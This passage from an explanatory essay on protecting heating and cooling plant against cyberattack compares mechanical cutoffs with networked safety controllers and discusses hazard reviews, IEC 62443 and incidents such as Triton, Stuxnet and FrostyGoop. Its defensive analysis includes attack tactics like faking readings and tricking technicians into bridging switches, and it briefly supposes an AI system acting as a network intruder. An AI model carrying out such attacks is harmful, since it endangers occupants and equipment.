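| Networked safety controller and relief valve | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| All three | At most 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

An owner choosing between the first two designs is trading a tenfold gain against a hundredfold loss. If attacks that reach both controllers happen more than about once in 1,100 years, the mechanical switch is the safer choice. Nobody can measure this rate for a single chiller, but few owners of networked buildings could confidently claim theirs is lower. A pressure switch is cheap, so an owner can avoid the choice by keeping one alongside the safety controller.

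An attacker who found the same flaw in 10,000 chillers could give all of them the same command on one hot afternoon, whereas random controller failures would never happen in all 10,000 at once. The expected number of bursts from such an attack would be one if the chillers had mechanical switches and 100 if they had networked safety controllers.

These figures assume the attack comes at an average moment. Just before its yearly test, the switch's probability of failure is about 0.02. If the same is true of the relief valve, an attack on that day has a 0.0004 chance of bursting the condenser, four times the average. While a technician has the switch bridged, the chance of a burst is 0.01, as high as with the networked safety controller. An attacker who can read the maintenance records may know which week the switch is bridged.

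An attacker can also try repeatedly if the switch resets itself. A compromised controller can restart the compressor after every reset, all night, and each stop wears the contactor that the switch relies on to stop the compressor. The 0.01 figure then no longer holds. A switch that must be reset by hand limits the attacker to one attempt per technician visit.

The protection the switch gives also depends on how it is wired. If firmware in the York chiller's motor drive reads the switch's signal and an attacker can alter that firmware, the switch can open without stopping the compressor, leaving only the relief valve as protection.

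### Security PHA Review

A process hazard analysis (PHA) is a study in which a team lists how a plant could suffer an accident, what would cause it and what would prevent it. Marszal and McGlone, of the consultancy Kenexis, go through the finished list again with an attacker in mind. Their Security PHA Review has four steps:

1. Take one accident scenario from the study.
2. Ask whether a command from a computer could produce its cause. A control valve that closes at the wrong time passes this test. An operator who opens a hand-cranked valve by mistake does not, and the team can set that scenario aside.
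3. Ask of each safeguard whether someone could defeat it through a computer. If even one is out of reach, the team treats the scenario as safe from cyberattack.
4. If every safeguard is within reach, look at the consequences. Ordinary network security can deal with a nuisance. For serious harm, add a safeguard that no computer can defeat, or else set a required level of network security.

Many of the safeguards that pass step 3 work by springs, so engineers sometimes call this a "spring" study.

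In one example, a vessel separates liquid from high-pressure fuel gas. A valve on the gas outlet controls the pressure, and the vessel may burst if the valve closes. The plant's control computer operates the valve, so an attacker could close it. The operator's alarm comes from the same computer, so the attacker could also silence it and freeze the display at the last normal reading. The vessel needs no change, however, because it also has a spring-loaded relief valve that is not connected to any computer, so the attacker could not disable it that way.

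The chiller's condenser passes for the same reason, but its evaporator may not. On the York machine, the program handles both low suction pressure and water that leaves too cold. If the flow switch is also only an input to that program, whoever controls the program can defeat every protection against ice. An owner worried about ice damage could add a water thermostat wired to stop the compressor directly. The thermostat would not trip falsely at startup, as a plain low-pressure switch can.

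Where no mechanical device fits, Marszal and McGlone suggest an "analog mimic". In a reactor that could overheat, the temperature sensor sends its reading to a safety controller as an electric current. A splitter feeds the same current to a simple relay, which cuts the power to a valve's coil when the current passes a limit. The relay works even if someone has rewritten the safety controller's program. But the relay and the controller share a sensor, so a sensor fault disables both, as would a change to the sensor's settings if the network allows one.

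Boiler designers usually follow codes based on long experience instead of carrying out a hazard study. Marszal and McGlone point out that such codes specify safeguards without describing the hazards behind them. For example, the American boiler code NFPA 85 requires the fuel valves to close when gas pressure is too high, but does not explain that too much gas can blow out the flame and the unburnt gas can then explode. A team has to reconstruct scenarios like this before it can ask which of them a computer could cause.

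The review's main attraction is that it is quick and needs no guess about how often attacks happen. Its weakness is that each answer is only yes or no. A chiller with only a relief valve passes, as does one that also has a mechanical switch, though the first is a hundred times more likely to burst in an attack. Even a good relief valve sometimes sticks, so Marszal and McGlone go too far when they claim that an attacker with full access to the controls of a properly reviewed plant could shut it down but do no physical damage. A shutdown can also be harmful in itself, as when the attacker's target is a heating supply in winter.

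A team can also approve a safeguard too easily. In the building with the frozen coil, the freeze thermostat was mechanical and hardwired, so it would have passed step 3. But it stopped only the supply fan, and a program controlled the damper that let in freezing air. The team needs to check whether the device can bring the equipment to a safe state even when an attacker controls every program.

### Methods that start from the network

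Under ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards from the International Society of Automation and the IEC, the owner divides the control equipment into groups called zones and identifies the connections between them, called conduits. Each zone gets a security level from 1 to 4. The level corresponds to a list of measures under seven headings, such as checking who is logging in, restricting the flow of data and responding to events in time, rather than to a probability, as a safety integrity level does.

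A zone's overall level is the lowest level it reaches under any heading. In an example from Marszal and McGlone, a zone has its own physically separate network and blocks all traffic except what is specifically allowed. It reaches only level 2, because levels 3 and 4 require a zone to be able to cut itself off from the outside in an emergency, and this one cannot.

Such an assessment can show that a chiller's controller and safety controller are in the same zone, and that an intruder in one could easily reach the other, but not what would happen to the chiller. Marszal and McGlone complain that network-centred methods leave out safeguards such as relief valves, which don't appear on a network diagram. They also object that the standard uses "detailed risk assessment" for a check on the devices' makes, models and software versions, which other engineers would call a design review. They have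 a commercial interest in hazard studies, but the criticism seems fair, because nobody can judge the danger of an open port without knowing what the equipment behind it can do.

Their method still relies on the standard when a plant cannot or will not add a mechanical safeguard. In that case, the review ends by setting a security level for the zone, and the standard describes how to reach that level.

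Britain's regulator, HSE, combined the two approaches to some extent. In March 2017 it published guidance, OG0086 (or OG86), for its inspectors of sites with major accident hazards, and it tried the guidance out in inspections from November 2017 to May 2018. Inspectors needed one consistent benchmark, so the guidance gave them HSE's interpretation of IEC 62443, NIST's advice and British government guidance (HSE, 2019). HSE did not think it proportionate to regulate every system, so it started with those that matter to major hazards or essential services, much as a hazard study would, and then asked how well the operator protected them.

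HSE has been moving from this guidance to the ISA/IEC 62443 standard. Two of its inspectors, Evans and Buttrick, presented the change to an engineering conference as a new regulatory benchmark in *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2025). According to *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a white paper from Capula, which sells services in this field, the switch took effect on 1 April 2026 for the highest tier of major-hazard sites where HSE expects enhanced security. *OG-0086 is being phased out* (2026), a notice from the consultancy exida for a webinar that September, describes the change as still under way. The HSE website now lists the guidance among documents more than six years old that The National Archives holds. These rules would not normally apply to an office building's chiller, but its owner can use the same standard.

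### Why both are needed

de Salis, who helps write both the security standards and the safety ones, argues that plants need independent barriers as well as protection for the network. The arithmetic supports this. The yearly risk from attacks is the number of successful intrusions a year multiplied by the chance that each one causes harm. Better network security reduces the first number, and a mechanical switch reduces the second.

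If better passwords and a separate network cut intrusions from one every ten years to one every hundred, the expected frequency of a burst falls from 0.00001 to 0.000001 a year with the mechanical switch, and from 0.001 to 0.0001 with the networked safety controller. The controller's improved figure is still ten times higher than the switch's figure before the improvements. But the switch doesn't stop an intruder from turning off the cooling or stealing data, and some protections have no simple mechanical form. A refrigerant leak detector, for example, normally contains firmware, which only access control can protect.

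Several barriers of the same kind may protect little better than one. An attacker who has found a way through one firewall can probably get through a second of the same make, so de Salis wants the defences to differ. In this account, zones only show how far an intruder could get, and something else has to stop the intruder or the damage. De Salis also recommends labelling every safeguard that must resist an attack, so that nobody alters it by mistake. A label on a plain mechanical contactor might keep a technician from replacing it with one that contains a microprocessor.

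The safety standards leave much of this to the engineer. IEC 61511 has required a security assessment since its 2016 edition, but StJohn-Green and Wetherill note that it neither defines the assessment nor specifies when to do it. They are wary of vendors who combine control and safety in one system but who also argue that the two are still independent enough. That argument may hold for random faults, but for attacks it depends on whether the system has flaws that nobody has found yet.

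### Triton

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, in the plant's safety instrumented system. The security company FireEye investigated and reported that December, in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"*, that the intruders had tried to reprogram the controllers. FireEye concluded that they were probably preparing to cause physical damage.

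A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and compare their results, so one faulty processor cannot cause or prevent a shutdown. During the intrusion, the processors' copies of the program failed a comparison check, so the controllers went to their safe state and the plant shut down. StJohn-Green and Wetherill infer that the intruders made a mistake. A US indictment unsealed in 2022 attributes two emergency shutdowns to the malware.

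So a check designed for random faults prevented the damage, or at least exposed the intruders before they had finished. An owner can't rely on that happening again, because three processors protect well against the failure of one but add no protection against a harmful program loaded correctly into all three.

The controllers also had a physical key switch, meant to stay in the "run" position except when an engineer was changing the program. Schneider Electric reported that the key had been in the "program" position at the time. Keeping it in the "run" position might not have been enough, because the US government's analysis, *HatMan*, found that the malware, once installed, could make changes whatever the key's position. This suggests that the firmware reads the key's position, as with the weaker kind of write-protect switch described earlier.

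StJohn-Green and Wetherill say that after the attack, at least one vendor advised its customers not to leave the safety system permanently connected to the control network.

### The early version of Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The better-known version changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium gas. An earlier version, which Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013) dates to 2007 at the latest, acted on the system that protected the centrifuges. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) reconstructs the attack.

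The centrifuges broke often, so the plant had a digital protection system to let production continue. When a machine began to vibrate, the system closed the valves around it to isolate it from the rest. The malware closed valves across whole groups of centrifuges, so gas kept entering but could not leave, and the pressure rose. Meanwhile, the malware showed the operators recordings of normal readings.

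In Langner's account, the valves that should have released excess gas also depended on electronic pressure controllers rather than springs. He found no sign that any independent protection limited the pressure. The attackers seem to have limited it themselves, because a sudden mass failure would have revealed them. Langner could not establish how much damage this version of the attack did. The attackers later switched to changing the centrifuges' speed.

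The intruders at the Saudi plant tried to remove a protection, while those at Natanz used one to create the danger. They could do this because the protection system could open and close valves, and closing a valve was safe for one broken centrifuge but harmful when it happened to all of them. A pressure switch in series with a contactor coil can only interrupt a current, so the worst anyone can do by operating it is stop the compressor. Designers can limit a digital protection in the same way by wiring its output so that it can stop the machine but never start it, though this works only where stopping is safe.

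The two cases show that capable attackers target digital protection layers, but not how often. Both attacks took far more skill and time than most people would put into attacking a chiller.

### Attacks on hardwired devices

People can also defeat a mechanical switch. StJohn-Green and Wetherill imagine a disgruntled employee who wants a storage tank to overflow. Someone who knows the instruments and can reach them could disable both the control and the safety system fairly easily. On a chiller, this would take a short wire across the pressure switch and a closed isolating valve below the relief valve.

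An attacker has to be in the plant room to fit the wire, though, so an intruder who works only through the network, whether a person or an AI system, cannot do it. A person on site can visit only a few plant rooms in a day and risks being seen, hurt or caught. Locks, seals and a second relief valve on a three-way valve make tampering harder, and a monthly check of the switch terminals would find the wire. Someone who can both enter the plant room and control the network can still do great damage, whatever switch is fitted.

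Tampering in the supply chain can affect many machines without the attacker visiting any of them. A dishonest or careless supplier could ship pressure switches with the wrong spring. A test with a gauge would reveal this, because a simple switch works the same way in a test as in an emergency. Firmware is harder to check, because a dishonest programmer can make it pass every test and fail on a chosen date. The owner's best defence is to test each switch on arrival by raising the real pressure, and to buy the second protective device from a different maker.

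Deceiving staff is probably the easiest route, because they have the physical access that the attacker lacks. An attacker who controls the fans can make the high-pressure switch trip repeatedly while the display shows normal pressure. To the technician this looks like a faulty switch, and technicians under stress do bridge faulty switches, which would disable the mechanical protection for the attacker. A plain pressure gauge on the pipe, not connected to the controller, lets the technician see that the pressure really is high. The rule against running the machine with a bridged switch has to apply even when everyone is sure that the switch is faulty.

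## Harm that a cutoff does not prevent

A mechanical pressure switch can keep an attacker from bursting a chiller's condenser, but the attacker can still leave the building without cooling. Cutoffs protect machines, mostly by stopping them, which leaves three kinds of harm possible. Stopping a machine can itself cause harm, as when heating shuts off during a freeze. A machine can also wear out or do its job badly while every reading stays within the permitted limits. Finally, an attacker can destroy the control equipment without damaging the machine it controls.

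### When stopping does the harm

On 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a Microsoft data centre in Sydney, and the dip in voltage shut down chillers on its roofs. According to Microsoft's account, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*, some chillers restarted by themselves but 13 needed a technician to restart them by hand. By the time technicians reached the last five, the water in the cooling circuit was so warm that it could damage the chillers, and a self-protection mechanism blocked the restart. The two halls they served needed at least four of their seven chillers and now had two at most. Some servers switched themselves off in the heat, and less than three hours after the dip the staff shut down the rest. With the servers off, the water cooled enough for the chillers to restart 38 minutes later.

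There was no attack, and the mechanism worked as intended. It protected the chillers to the detriment of the servers they cooled.

For most heating and cooling machines, the safe state is off. The machine can stay off indefinitely, but whatever it heats or cools has only a limited time before it reaches a harmful temperature. If nothing inside the space produces heat, a simple formula gives a rough estimate:

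time available = τ × ln(D₀ / D₁)

D₀ is the temperature difference between the space and its surroundings when the machine stops, and D₁ is the difference at which harm begins. The time constant τ is how long the difference takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. It is longer for a space with thick insulation or heavy contents. The figures below are illustrative.

| Space | At the stop | Surroundings | Harm begins | τ | Time available |
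|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House in winter | 20°C | −10°C | 0°C | 40 hours | 44 hours |
| Cold room for food | 2°C | 25°C | 8°C | 20 hours | 6 hours |
| Vaccine freezer | −20°C | 20°C | −15°C | 30 hours | 4 hours |

The vaccine freezer can safely stay off only if an alarm reaches someone who can move the stock within four hours. If a cutoff with manual reset trips unnoticed on a Friday evening, it will protect the compressor, but the vaccines will be ruined by Monday. Since the stock may be worth far more than the compressor, an owner could reasonably choose automatic reset for the motor's overload protector and accept more wear. This reasoning doesn't apply to the high-pressure switch, because a burst circuit can injure people. A second freezer with its own controller and power supply is a better way to protect the stock than a weaker cutoff.

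Vaccine refrigerators are even harder to protect, because neither leaving the compressor on nor leaving it off is safe. Many vaccines have to stay between 2°C and 8°C and lose their strength if they freeze. A low-temperature cutoff can prevent freezing, but it can't keep the vaccines from getting too warm.

Without heating, a house takes nearly two days to cool to freezing, but well before then pipes in a cold loft can freeze and old or ill people can become seriously unwell. A boiler that has lost its water or its flame should still stay off, so the heat has to come from elsewhere, such as a second boiler or electric heaters. If there is no other heat, draining the pipes at least protects the plumbing.

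In hospital ventilation, the safe state can differ from room to room. NHS England's *Health Technical Memorandum 03-01 Specialised ventilation for healthcare premises* (2021) recommends switching a system off when nobody needs it, or turning it down where a room must keep some minimum condition. But patients may be especially vulnerable to airborne infection, and some rooms need moving air to contain a hazard. New endoscopy rooms, for example, are kept at negative pressure, partly because a patient may breathe out drug-resistant tuberculosis during the procedure. The extract fan removes more air than the supply fan delivers, so air leaks into the room, not out.

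If the supply fan in such a room stops, the extract fan still draws air inwards and the infection stays contained. If the extract fan stops while the supply fan keeps running, air flows from the room into the corridor, so an interlock should stop the supply fan whenever the extract fan fails. In a conventional operating theatre, clean supply air keeps the pressure higher than in the corridor so that the corridor's air stays out, and stopping the supply fan during surgery lets that air in.

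A freeze thermostat stops the supply fan to protect a coil from freezing, and in a hospital this could happen during surgery. The thermostat should still be kept, because a burst coil would stop ventilation for days instead of minutes. Designers can make a trip unlikely by fitting a heater ahead of the coil and an alarm that sounds at a slightly higher temperature than the cutoff. If the fan still stops, a standby air-handling unit can take over.

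### Lviv, January 2024

Late on 22 January 2024, attackers disrupted a heating company whose facility served more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine. Fixing the problem took almost two days, and the temperature outside was below zero. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) describe the incident in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, written for the industrial security company Dragos.

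The attackers replaced the firmware on the heating controllers with an older version that lacked the monitoring the company used, so the operators could no longer see what was happening. They also made the controllers report inaccurate measurements. SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City's Residents Without Heating* adds that the controllers reported cold water as hot. The system therefore stopped heating the water and pumped it cold to homes in hundreds of buildings. The attackers had deliberately caused the same error that a lamp causes when it is placed beneath a thermostat.

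Sources differ on how many homes were affected and how certain it is that FrostyGoop was used. The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* quotes Ukraine's security service as saying that the attack affected more than 600 households and that the company restored services quickly. Graham and colleagues' figure of 600 buildings came from a centre within the same service, so one of the two figures may well be a mistranslation. Local reports placed the outage in a district of about 100,000 people, which fits 600 buildings better than 600 households. Graham and colleagues conclude that FrostyGoop was used, while Dragos' *How to Protect Against FrostyGoop* says only that this is likely.

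A high-temperature limit or a relief valve would not have helped in Lviv, because cold water in a heating system does not endanger the equipment. The attackers did not try to destroy the controllers, and all the harm came from the loss of heat.

A signature check on the firmware might not have helped if the older version genuinely came from the maker. To prevent this kind of change, a device must also reject any version older than the one installed, unless someone on site approves the change.

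### A thermostat that can only add heat

A cheap protection against a controller that withholds heat is a frost thermostat, a mechanical switch with its own sensor that closes when a room gets too cold, at 5°C for example. Cutoffs are in series with the controller's output, so they can only interrupt it. The frost thermostat is in parallel, so it can only add a call for heat:

burner runs = (controller calls or frost thermostat calls) and every limit is closed

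The high-temperature limit, the low-water cutoff and the flame control must be wired after the point where the calls for heat from the controller and the frost thermostat join, so that the frost thermostat can override the controller but not the cutoffs. The thermostat must also start the pump, or the heat will stay in the boiler. Because the controller no longer regulates the water temperature, the frost circuit also needs an ordinary water thermostat, set well below the limit. Otherwise the water could heat up until the limit trips, and a manual-reset limit would then leave the building cold.

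With this circuit, an intruder who turns off the heating can let the house cool from 20°C to 5°C but no further. The pipes survive, but the occupants are still miserable. In a care home, the owner would want a setting nearer 18°C, which uses more energy if the thermostat takes over when the rooms are empty.

Unlike most cutoffs, the circuit carries no current until the building is cold, so a broken wire can go unnoticed until the first hard frost. Someone has to test the circuit every autumn by cooling the sensor and checking that the burner lights and warm water reaches the radiators.

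In a district heating system, a thermostat in each building could open the valve that admits hot water from the street. Some of these valves work by the expansion of a liquid and need no electricity. A spring can also hold the valve open when power fails, unlike the spring on a gas valve, which closes it. These measures would protect a building whose own controller was giving false readings, but not one whose supply from the street was already cold, so a town would need the same kind of protection at the heating plant too.

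### Wear inside the limits

A compressor motor draws several times its normal current at each start, which heats the windings and erodes the contactor. The bearings may also run briefly with too little oil. One start does almost no harm, and no pressure or temperature limit responds to the number of starts.

Suppose a compressor lasts for 100,000 starts. At 20 starts a day, it would last nearly 14 years. A faulty or compromised controller that starts it every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would wear it out in less than a year, perhaps without ever tripping a cutoff.

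Timers that enforce a minimum off time or a minimum time between starts limit the damage. A Trane chiller manual on ManualsOnline describes a start-to-start timer that uses a real-time clock and allows no extra start after a power failure, so cycling the power does not shorten the wait. But the interval is a setpoint in the chiller's controller, and someone who took over the controller might be able to reduce it. A delay relay in the contactor's coil circuit, set by a dial on its case, does the same job and cannot be reached over the network.

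The right interval is a compromise between compressor wear and delayed cooling. In the example, raising it from 5 to 20 minutes would extend the compressor's life under constant switching from about one year to nearly four, but a cold room would also wait longer for cooling it needs. Even the longer interval only slows the wear. With a mechanical counter on the contactor, a technician who expects 600 starts since last month and finds 8,600 knows that something is wrong, even if the controller's records look normal.

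Temperatures within the limits can also harm the contents or the occupants. A cold room held at 10°C spoils food even though its compressor is running well within its limits. Holding a hot-water tank at 40°C saves energy, but *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, grows well at that temperature. Too low a setpoint can also damage the heating equipment, since acid condensation corrodes older boilers if the returning water is too cool. None of these conditions would trip a high-temperature limit.

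An alarm is more useful than a cutoff in these cases. A thermometer with its own sensor, battery and a way to call someone can reveal that the food is too warm even if the controller shows 3°C. It would also have shown that the readings in Lviv were false, though an alarm only helps if somebody can then do something about the heat.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national incident-response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

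Each farm connects to the grid through a substation, where a computer called a remote terminal unit sends readings to the grid operator and carries out the operator's commands. At most of the farms, the attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto this unit, so it kept restarting and never ran. At farms with another make of unit, they deleted the unit's files. The operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, though losing all 30 sites would not have made the Polish grid unstable.

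In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them. A disabled relay can't open its circuit breaker during a short circuit, so a substation may be unsafe even while electricity is still flowing. Until someone replaces the relay, the equipment relies on whatever backup protection it has.

Some of the remote terminal units could have checked the signature on new firmware, but owners had to turn this feature on, and none had. Even with the feature on, a flaw that the maker fixed in a later version could have let the attackers bypass it. In an alert reprinted in Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, CISA tells owners to install updates that allow such checks and, if they can't update soon, to plan for devices that no longer work at all.

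The attackers also struck two plants that produce both heat and electricity. At the larger one, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software blocked malware meant to destroy the plant's data. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attack did reach the machinery at the smaller one, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people.

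At about seven in the morning, the plant's steam turbine and process water treatment system shut down. The attackers had stopped the PLCs and set a password that kept the staff from restarting them or changing their programs. Maintenance was under way that day, so the plant at first blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska treated it as another attack because it knew of the others.

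The operators began recovery at about half past seven. They returned the PLCs to their factory settings, which removed the password, and reloaded the programs from the backups they had. The attackers remained active in the network until after ten. Even so, the outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. CERT Polska credits the operators' prompt response and does not mention any mechanical protection that maintained the heat supply.

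Recovery took almost two days in Lviv and much less at the Polish plant, but two incidents are too few to establish which difference between them mattered most. The Polish plant may have recovered faster partly because a stopped turbine is obvious at once. In Lviv the controllers kept running and reported that the water was hot, and the operators had lost the means to check.

### Running without the controller

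CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), written with three other US agencies, advises owners to keep the ability to run their equipment manually and to practise doing so. It also calls for routine tests of backups, standby systems and fail-safe mechanisms.

Manual operation can be as simple as a switch marked HAND that powers a pump or compressor without the controller. Hardwired cutoffs still work in HAND if the designer has put them in the same circuit. But a technician running the York chiller this way would lose its unloading, its software cutoff and its protection against cold water, and would need to watch the gauges constantly.

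In the Sydney outage, staff quickly ran out of time to reset the chillers by hand. Three people were available, and the chillers were spread over the roofs of a large site. Microsoft temporarily raised the night team to seven, but concluded that three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers serving the most heavily loaded halls. Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data centres in the region, prefers to leave such work to software, and the company changed its chiller management system so that the chillers restart automatically.

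For a voltage dip, Hughes is surely right, since software can restart 13 chillers faster than anyone can climb to a roof. CISA's advice is for when that software is out of action. An owner needs both, but the better the automatic restart works, the less practice staff get, so regular drills have to replace the experience that small failures used to provide.

Backups of the control logic made the Polish recovery possible, and Ryan's frozen coil shows the damage that can follow when there are none. The owner should keep backups offline, on a disk or drive that is disconnected between uses, because an attacker who can erase a controller can often erase the server that holds its backup. The owner should also keep several dated versions, in case someone altered the program before the latest backup, and store the setpoints with them.

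Restoring a backup requires a working device. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers also damaged a controller that they had used to enter the network. A factory reset did not get it working again, and CERT Polska's laboratory could not recover any data from it. Such a device, like a remote terminal unit with ruined firmware, may need replacing, so the owner needs a spare.

Ordinary failure rates are a bad guide to how many spares to keep. Suppose an owner has 30 sites, each with a controller that fails once in twenty years, and a replacement takes two months to arrive. On average, 30 × 1/20 × 2/12 = 0.25 controllers fail during those two months, and two spares would be enough more than 99% of the time. An attack like the one on the Polish farms could require 30 spares in one morning. Few owners will buy that many, so it makes sense to decide in advance which sites get the first spares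 and which can run in HAND for weeks.

The spares should be stored unpowered and disconnected. Before installing one, the owner has to disconnect the site from outside networks, change the passwords and close the route the attackers used. Otherwise the attackers can destroy the replacement as easily as the original.

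## The argument for defence in depth and the objections to it

Defence in depth is the use of several protections so that no single failure leads to harm. A chiller with a controller, a pressure switch and a relief valve is a small example. The reasoning behind it has four premises:

1. Nobody can show that a complex controller is free of dangerous errors.
2. Physical damage passes through a few measurable quantities, such as pressure and temperature.
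3. Engineers can thoroughly test a simple device that acts on one of these quantities.
4. Protections of different kinds seldom fail together.

If these premises are true, then simple, separate protections should set the limits within which a complex controller works. Each premise needs some qualification, and some critics doubt that adding protections makes a dangerous system any safer.

### The five levels in nuclear safety

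*Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017) dates the introduction of defence in depth in nuclear safety to the 1960s and early 1970s. Reactor designers started with the barriers between radioactive material and the public, which in a water-cooled reactor are the fuel itself, its metal cladding, the cooling circuit and the containment building. An accident can damage these barriers, so they also need protection.

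*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10), a 1996 report by the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), says that designers at first had three levels of protection: generous margins, control of abnormal operation, and safety systems for the accidents they had foreseen. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 drew attention to worse accidents and to emergencies outside the plant. Yllera's *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (2017) traces the present five levels to a 1988 report. A chiller has rough counterparts to all five levels.

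| Level | Purpose in a nuclear plant | Rough counterpart on a chiller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | A condenser with capacity to spare, kept clean |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Extra fans, unloading, the software cutoff |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers foresaw | High-pressure switch and relief valve |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Ventilation of the plant room after a leak |
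| 5 | Reduce the harm from radioactive releases outside the plant | Evacuation of the building |

The IAEA calls the independence of the levels a key element of defence in depth. It also says that a plant may not keep running without one part of its defence just because the others still work. Under that rule, a working relief valve would not justify running equipment with a bridged pressure switch.

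The report calls for physical separation and diversity so that one cause does not disable several safety systems. Separation helps against fire and flood, and diversity helps against mistakes in design, manufacture and maintenance. The report warns that a flood or an earthquake could start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. The earthquake and tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi did both in 2011. Veneau and colleagues, who work for the French electricity company EDF, think the accident confirmed the merits of defence in depth. It confirmed the report's warning at least as clearly, because one wave reached equipment on which several levels of defence relied. IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends the concept to small modular reactors.

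In network security, "defence in depth" has a looser meaning. A company may use the term for its firewall, password checks, encryption and monitoring, although all four are software and one administrator may control them all. These layers lie along an intruder's path, and many only slow the intruder down or raise an alarm. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* finds the same weakness in the physical barriers around nuclear sites, which are not independent layers because each one detects or delays an intruder and needs somebody to respond.

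Layers of this kind are worth having, but a chiller protected only by them would not satisfy the third and fourth premises. Nobody can test a firewall as thoroughly as a pressure switch, and one stolen password may let an attacker through several layers.

### What testing can show about a controller

Because a program's errors are present from the start, whether it fails depends on the conditions that the machine meets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat those conditions as a stream of random inputs. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, then over N inputs

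probability of failure = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ Np

The two NASA researchers chose a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission as a target suited to systems on which lives depend. A program that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours, so p, the chance of failure on each input, can be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, testers would wait on average 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy of the program, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

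Correcting errors as they appear does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd error would take about 340,000 years.

A chiller can have a much higher failure rate than one in a billion. In the earlier example, the controller, the switch and the relief valve together kept the rate to 0.00001 bursts a year. If the controller had to achieve that rate alone, the maker would have to watch 10,000 chillers for ten years to expect one burst, and every change to the program would cast doubt on the evidence collected so far. With the switch and the valve in place, the controller can be allowed to fail dangerously once in ten years, and 100 chillers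 would have about ten such failures in a year. The IAEA likewise argues that in a reactor plant with several independent levels of protection, each part needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can observe failure rates of that size.

The first premise is about complex controllers and does not apply to some software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify a program's reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where this is possible, he thinks engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

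### The Therac-25 and the Therac-20

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with electrons, which it swept across the treatment area to spread the dose. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target that turned them into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, from a total of eleven machines.

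The previous model, the Therac-20, also had a computer, but AECL and a French partner had added it to a machine that could work without one. They kept that machine's protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied more on software.

One of the program's errors could make it skip a check of the turntable. The program ran the check only if a stored number was not zero. While it waited for the operator, it added one to this number several hundred times. The number could not go above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero. At a hospital in Yakima, Washington, the operator gave the "set" command just as the number returned to zero. The beam came on at full energy with no target in place and no sweeping, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads (a unit of radiation dose) instead of 86.

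Ordinary testing was unlikely to find this. AECL's quality manager told users that the software had been through 2,700 hours of tests, but under questioning said he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

A different error caused two overdoses in Tyler, Texas. If the operator changed the type of treatment and finished editing within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the program kept the old settings. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, then looked for the same error in a Therac-20 that he used for teaching. That machine had blown fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week. He traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing, which triggered the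 error. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because separate circuits kept the beam from turning on.

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 had the same software error, but only the Therac-20 had hardware to contain it, so the comparison is better evidence than most accidents provide. The machines differed in other ways, but the protective circuits are enough to explain why the Therac-20's patients came to no harm. AECL eventually added a circuit to the Therac-25 that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software does. A US Food and Drug Administration official wrote that nobody could be sure that every software error had been found, but that the added hardware and software protections would prevent further catastrophes.

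A mathematical proof that the program matched its specification might have caught both errors, which were coding mistakes. Proof would help less with most other accidents. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson (2017) finds in *The Therac-25* that nearly all accidents involving software came from flawed requirements. A program can satisfy its specification and still be dangerous in a situation that nobody considered.

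### Accidents in which nothing fails

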